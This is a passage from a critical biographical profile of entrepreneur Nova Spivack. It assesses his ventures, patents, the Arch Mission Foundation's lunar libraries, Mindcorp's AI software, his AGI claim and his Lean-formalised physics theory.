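The Daily Dot, an online newspaper about life on the internet, launched in August 2011. Spivack co-founded it with Nicholas White, a newspaper executive who ran it, and Josh Jones-Dilworth. They thought most reporting about the web was for people in the technology industry, and they wanted a "hometown newspaper" for the far larger number of people who spent their days online. Unlike Bottlenose, the Daily Dot relied on journalists to decide what mattered. By January 2015, according to Spivack, it had more than 20 million readers a month. His updated list describes it as active.

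Klout scored people's influence on social media. Spivack came across the company in 2009 while judging a start-up competition at the SXSW festival, and became its first outside investor and an adviser. The venture firm Kleiner Perkins invested later. Lithium, which sold software for managing online communities, bought Klout in 2014 for a reported $200 million and closed the service in 2018. This was the largest reported sale among Spivack's ventures of this period, but the size of his stake is not public. The short version of his biography lists Klout among the ventures he "helped to build", which is fair for an early adviser but could wrongly suggest that he founded it.

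In 2017 Spivack put his "batting average" on the studio ventures at about 50%, compared with 10% for ordinary venture capital. He lists seven projects and marks three as sold, two as active and two as closed. But two of the three sold, Live Matrix and Klout, began before the studio did, and one of the active projects is a nonprofit. That leaves Bottlenose as the studio's only sale on the list and The Daily Dot as its only surviving business. He says he produced nearly a dozen ventures, so those not on the list may have raised the average. But he does not define success, and a sale at an undisclosed price may lose money for investors.

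### The patents and the famous buyers

Spivack's biography also credits him with "nearly 100 patents". *Nova Spivack*, an inventor profile on the site Patent Leaderboard, lists 53 granted US patents, so the total could approach 100 only if it included applications or foreign patents. Trea lists 15 published applications naming both Spivack and ter Heide, alongside six granted patents. Some of those applications led to the patents, so adding the two figures would count some inventions twice. uspto.report lists further applications under his name, including two from 2022 on security devices, but gives no total. The figure of nearly 100 may well be accurate if it covers both patents and applications.

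The same sentence of the biography credits his ventures and patents together with "acquisitions by Apple, Facebook, Samsung, Disney, and others". If this refers to company sales, it has almost no support, because none of the four named companies is known to have bought Radar Networks, Live Matrix, Klout or Bottlenose. Apple bought Siri, but Spivack's link to that company was indirect.

The evidence supports the claim better for patents. Patent Leaderboard lists Samsung as the owner of six of his patents and Apple as the owner of one. At least two of Samsung's are from 2020, when his patents were mainly about augmented reality, which places digital objects in a view of the real world. The site does not list Disney or Facebook as owners, but such lists can miss sales made after a patent is granted. Spivack says Disney bought the HyperTV patents but does not say what Facebook bought.

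## Present work: the Arch Mission Foundation, Mindcorp and formal research

In his current biography, Nova Spivack writes that he is chief executive of Mindcorp, chairman of the Arch Mission Foundation and a director of the Common Crawl Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes free copies of billions of web pages. The Arch Mission Foundation's *Our Team* also lists him as chairman. His claim to be a Common Crawl director seems to be out of date. Common Crawl called him a board member in January 2012, but in November 2025 its *Our Team* listed only Gil Elbaz, Eva Ho and Michael Birnbach as directors and did not include Spivack among the advisers or former members.

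Spivack no longer mentions Magical, the studio he set up after Bottlenose. Encyclopedia entries still list him as its chief executive, and the Arch Mission Foundation's profile, *Nova Spivack*, lists him as the studio's founder. He does mention Fuzionaire, a chemistry company he co-founded with Nick Slavin and Anton Toutov, who developed its technology at Caltech. Its spin-out, Fuzionaire Diagnostics, is working on radioactive markers for PET scans.

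### How Arch Mission stores its libraries

Spivack and Slavin started the Arch Mission Foundation in 2015, and its website names Matthew Hoerl as a third founder. They wanted to put copies of human knowledge in many places around the solar system so that no single disaster could destroy them all. Several people from Spivack's earlier career help the foundation. The advisers include Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive, whom Spivack knew from Thinking Machines, and Adam Cheyer, who built Siri's core software. Josh Jones-Dilworth, a co-founder of The Daily Dot, directs marketing.

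Hard drives and DVDs wear out within decades, so the foundation uses more durable materials. For its first discs, a laser made microscopic marks inside quartz. Engineers call the method 5D storage because each mark stores information in its size, orientation and three-dimensional position. Peter Kazansky, who invented it at the University of Southampton, made five discs for the foundation, each holding Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* trilogy in about 3 megabytes. The material can reportedly withstand 1,000°C and stay readable for up to 14 billion years, though researchers can only extrapolate that lifespan from short tests.

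The lunar libraries use 25 thin layers of nickel. The first four layers carry about 60,000 pages as tiny images, which a finder could read with a microscope. These pages include textbooks, language guides and instructions for decoding the deeper layers, which store the remaining pages digitally. The whole library has 30 million pages, so a finder with only a microscope could read about 0.2% of it. To read the rest, the finder would have to understand the instructions and build a machine that could follow them.

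The foundation has also stored data in DNA. Software converts a file's binary digits into a sequence of DNA's four chemical bases, and a laboratory manufactures that sequence. In the simplest scheme, each base stands for two digits. The foundation stored 20,000 images and 20 books this way, and put the decoding instructions on the nickel.

### What happened to each library

| Date | Spacecraft | Confirmed outcome | Still presumed |
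|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2018 | Tesla car on SpaceX's first Falcon Heavy rocket | The disc went into orbit around the Sun | The disc is intact and readable |
| 11 April 2019 | Beresheet, from the Israeli nonprofit SpaceIL | The lander crashed on the Moon | Some or all of the nickel survived |
| 18 January 2024 | Astrobotic's Peregrine | The lander burned up over the South Pacific | Nothing |
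| 22 February 2024 | Intuitive Machines' Odysseus | The lander reached the Moon and stayed in contact for a week | The library is undamaged |

The Falcon Heavy delivery began with a tweet in December 2017, when Spivack heard that Elon Musk planned to launch his own car on the rocket's test flight and offered him a disc to go with it. Spivack expects the library on the disc to last up to billions of years. The quartz might last that long, but projections of the car's orbit extend only millions of years. In February 2018 the foundation also sent a copy of Wikipedia into low Earth orbit, where satellites eventually fall back into the atmosphere.

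Spivack writes that the Beresheet mission made him "the first civilian to land something on another planetary body". This claim is generous, because SpaceIL and Israel Aerospace Industries built the lander, and it was destroyed when it crashed. The foundation argued that the library's nickel was tough enough to survive, which is plausible, but nobody has seen the library since.

The foundation had also put tardigrades in this library without announcing it. These microscopic animals can survive for years in a dried-out, inactive state. When the news came out in August 2019, Spivack called himself a "space pirate" who had contaminated the Moon. Some scientists replied that tardigrades had probably reached the Moon already. The animals need water to revive, so any that survived the crash could not have become active on the dry surface. The stronger objection was that a private group had sent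 living things to the Moon without telling the public. In his current biography, Spivack writes that the library was "rumored" to hold "alleged Tardigrades" and the DNA of 25 people, which is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2019.

Peregrine was supposed to carry a larger collection. According to Arch Mission Foundation's *The Lunar Library II (Astrobotic, 2024)*, it had more than 60 million pages, including Wikipedia, books from Project Gutenberg and a key to 5,000 languages. A fault after launch prevented the lander from reaching the Moon. NASA reported that it made a controlled re-entry after 10 days and 13 hours in space. Hoerl told Scientific American, in *Peregrine, a Private U.S. Moon Lander, Burns Up in Earth's Atmosphere*, that he supported the decision to destroy the lander because destroying it kept the space between Earth and the Moon clear for later missions.

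Odysseus landed five weeks later. It tipped over but kept transmitting until 29 February, so the library very probably arrived intact. Spivack says the library will last up to 5 billion years and contains no biological material. He calls it "the Second Lunar Library", although the foundation had already given that name to the library on Peregrine, which his biography leaves out. The Odysseus library was the third the foundation sent towards the Moon and the second to get there.

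### Mindcorp and the argument for a layer above language models

Mindcorp sells research and analysis software called Cognition. *Cognition is All You Need* (Spivack, Douglas and colleagues, March 2024) sets out the thinking behind it. The title plays on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models.

Spivack and his three Mindcorp co-authors argued that a language model imitates reasoning by predicting likely text, and makes more errors as a problem gets longer and more complicated. A chatbot can therefore speed up professional work without reliably improving it. They proposed a "Cognitive Layer", separate software that would plan and reason, using language models as tools. It would be neuro-symbolic, combining neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with explicit rules and structured knowledge. Twine's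 ontology had been an earlier attempt to give software structured knowledge.

Suppose a toy maker asks whether it should start selling in Brazil. A chatbot might write an answer in one go. The kind of system Spivack and his colleagues described would first draw up a plan, with separate tasks for market size, competition and import rules. It would assign each task to a software agent, which would use a language model to read and summarise documents. Ordinary software would do the calculations. The system would keep its findings in a shared memory, check them against each other, revise the plan if something was missing and ask a person for help if needed.

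The paper's evidence for the weakness of chatbots is mixed. Researchers at Harvard and Boston Consulting Group found that management consultants who used a chatbot were 19 percentage points more likely to make errors on work beyond the model's abilities. But in the same study, access to the chatbot raised the performance of the less skilled half by 43% and the more skilled half by 17%. Another of the cited experiments found that people wrote better and faster. These results are consistent with chatbots helping with some tasks and harming others, but they don't support the paper's much stronger claim that language models are "not even theoretically capable" of the reasoning that serious professional work needs. Spivack and his colleagues based that claim partly on the work of Kristinn Thórisson, who co-founded Radar Networks with Spivack.

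They also predicted that further improvements to models would bring limited benefits, because existing ones were "already good enough", and that investors' money would be better spent on the layer above. The part about the layer above has held up well. Developers now routinely surround models with software for planning, memory, tools and checking, and much of what the paper called Cognitive AI resembles what the industry now calls agents. The part about models has held up less well. Since the paper appeared, developers have trained models to work through long problems before answering, which has made both the models and the agents built on them far more capable.

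In a post listed in his blog's *Category Archives*, Spivack describes how Gauss, an AI agent from the company Math, Inc., translated a prize-winning proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions into Lean, a proof assistant that checks each logical step of a formally written proof. Gauss wrote more than 200,000 lines in two weeks, with no existing blueprint. Pairing an agent with a strict logical checker is close to the combination that Spivack recommended. The project also shows how much multi-step reasoning a system built on language models can now do.

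### Cognition in use

*Mindcorp*, a listing in the software directory G2, describes Cognition as a network of more than 10,000 "Artificial Cognitive Experts" that each specialise in a field or business function and work with human teams. Each expert may be little more than instructions and reference material for a general language model, so the number is a poor measure of the product's knowledge. *HFS Hot Tech*, a profile by the analyst firm HFS Research, also mentions a fact-checking system.

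Spivack argues that separate checking might be useful because a model cannot reliably check its work within the conversation that produced it. In the abstract of a paper listed in *Category Archives*, he cites research in which AI systems reviewing their own reasoning confirmed their first answer more than 90% of the time, whether or not it was right.

Most of the evidence that anyone uses Cognition comes from Kearney, a management consultancy. HFS Research reported that Kearney was already using the product for analysis and that it was "starting to scale" at other large companies, which the HFS summary does not name. *Scale AI and technology transformation with greater speed and confidence*, Kearney's page about its business partners, gives the example of a global sports organisation that wanted more sponsorship revenue and received a 75-page guide to the market, produced in four hours.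 Kearney says this saved about half the effort of the project.

If the four hours cover the whole job, the guide took about three minutes a page. That is impressively fast, but Kearney does not say how it measured the saving, whether the guide was good or whether an ordinary chatbot could have done the same. Kearney also has a commercial interest, because it presents Mindcorp as a partner in its client work. Gillis Jonk of Kearney co-wrote a paper with Spivack in June 2025 on the limits of AI knowledge, so the relationship goes beyond a single project, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a list of independent customers. Bottlenose had a similar relationship with KPMG.

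Spivack's two-sentence announcement, *Mindcorp.ai Launches Enterprise Superintelligence*, describes the product in much grander terms. "Superintelligence" usually means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in almost every field, and the announcement offers no test of that claim. Kearney's two figures are the only performance numbers in any of these accounts, and neither measures the quality of the work.

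By March 2026 Spivack was claiming to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He announced the experimental system, Magenta-1, in *I Have Built a Working AGI*. It grew out of his thinking at Mindcorp. He writes that Magenta-1 is self-aware, improves itself and "out-thinks me, on topics I am expert on". It works on research and analysis, cannot trade shares or otherwise act on the world, and needs his approval before it changes its own code.

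Spivack admits that nobody has an objective definition of AGI, and bases his claim to have built one on what he has observed. He gives no test results, examples of the system's work or comparison with other systems. Someone who has spent months building a system is badly placed to judge it alone, and current language models can also surprise experts in their own fields. The post is therefore weak evidence that he had built an AGI.

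### A theory of physics, checked in Lean

In April 2026 Spivack introduced a research programme he calls Reflexive Reality. In it he returns to an interest from his student years, when he spent hundreds of hours at MIT running cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. He was drawn to the computer scientist Ed Fredkin's idea that the universe might literally be software.

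The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, contains about 25 numbers that physicists have to measure because the theory does not explain them. In *Introducing My Formal Research Program*, Spivack says he can derive them. He starts by assuming that the universe has no "outside", meaning that nothing external chose its laws.

In one branch of the programme, No External Model Selection (NEMS), Spivack tries to establish what must be true of any such universe. He says this work proves, among other results, that the universe must have the Standard Model's forces and exactly three families of matter particles. He also ran a computer search through 34,560 candidate universes and reports that twelve passed his tests, all with those features. The search can rule out only the candidates he included, using the tests he chose.

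The other branch, the Universal Generative Principle (UGP), tries to find the actual numbers. It begins with a short formula:

p(L, C, R) = C + R − CR − LCR

L, C and R are the values of a cell's left neighbour, the cell itself and its right neighbour. The arithmetic uses only the numbers 0 to 6 and wraps around, so 6 + 1 = 0. If every cell holds 0 or 1, the formula gives the cell's next value under Rule 110, a cellular automaton. For example, three 1s give 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, while a 0 followed by two 1s gives 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 1. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given enough space and time. Spivack applies the formula repeatedly and takes the constants of physics from the resulting patterns. He reports that this reproduces the masses of nine particles with a typical error of 0.293%, without adjusting anything to fit.

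In *Research*, Spivack counts 235 records from the programme on Zenodo, an online research archive, with 141 for NEMS and related work and 94 for UGP. They include software, tutorials and data as well as papers. Zenodo gives a permanent identifier to whatever researchers upload, so the total measures his output rather than its acceptance among physicists. In September 2026 the Lean code had 279,920 lines and contained 12,553 theorems and lemmas.

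Spivack says that AI did not originate the ideas or direct the theory, which he traces to the 1990s. He used it to explore and attack ideas, analyse data, help write and debug the Lean proofs, manage the project and draft documents. He had tried to formalise earlier versions in older programming languages but found the task too large, and he credits AI with making it manageable. This is believable, because Gauss's two-week proof was more than two-thirds the length of Spivack's entire code base, so that much code no longer implies decades of human labour. The boundary between "theoretical explorations" with AI and originating ideas is less clear, and only Spivack's working records could settle it.

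### What Lean can and cannot confirm

Lean checks whether a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms (statements accepted without proof), but not whether those definitions describe the world. If someone defines a swan as a white bird of a certain shape, Lean will accept a proof that all swans are white, even though black swans exist. Similarly, Lean can confirm that Spivack's formula produces a particular number, but only experiment can show that the number is the mass of an electron.

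Axioms matter for a similar reason. A programmer can add a new one to Lean and then prove whatever follows from it. Spivack states a policy of "zero custom axioms" and describes his main physics library as having none, but further down the same page he lists 98 "disclosed named axioms" for it. The library has 392 modules in the first description and 438 in the second, so he may have added the axioms as it grew and left the older text in place. The axioms could be harmless if they stand for established mathematics that nobody has yet written in Lean. But if any of them contain assumptions about physics, the results that depend on them do not follow from "pure number theory", contrary to what he says. Readers can check, because Lean will list the axioms behind any theorem.

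Spivack also cites a comparative assessment that ranks his theory against its rivals, but it is one of the programme's own papers, and he cites no review by an outside physicist. According to the assessment, about 37 of roughly 40 predictions fall within one standard error of the measured value. That is closer than expected even for a correct theory, which would normally miss by more than one standard error about 13 times in 40 because measurements scatter around the true value. The published errors may be too large, or the measurements may not be independent. But physicists already knew most of these values, and an author who knows the target can choose formulas that hit it, even unintentionally.

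Predictions of things nobody has measured are therefore a better test. Spivack predicts an undiscovered particle with a mass of 211.9 MeV, about 415 times that of an electron, which he says the Belle II experiment in Japan could detect. Finding it would strongly support the theory, but failing to find it would count against the theory only if the theory also predicts how often the particle should appear.

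He also predicts that experiments will never find axions, hypothetical particles that many physicists have proposed as dark matter. A single confirmed axion would refute the theory, but continued failure to find one would support it only weakly, because many other theories do without axions too. Spivack makes a more precisely testable prediction about an angle that describes how neutrinos and their antimatter counterparts behave differently. He puts it at 205.71 degrees, four-sevenths of a full circle, and DUNE, a neutrino experiment under construction in the United States, should measure it.
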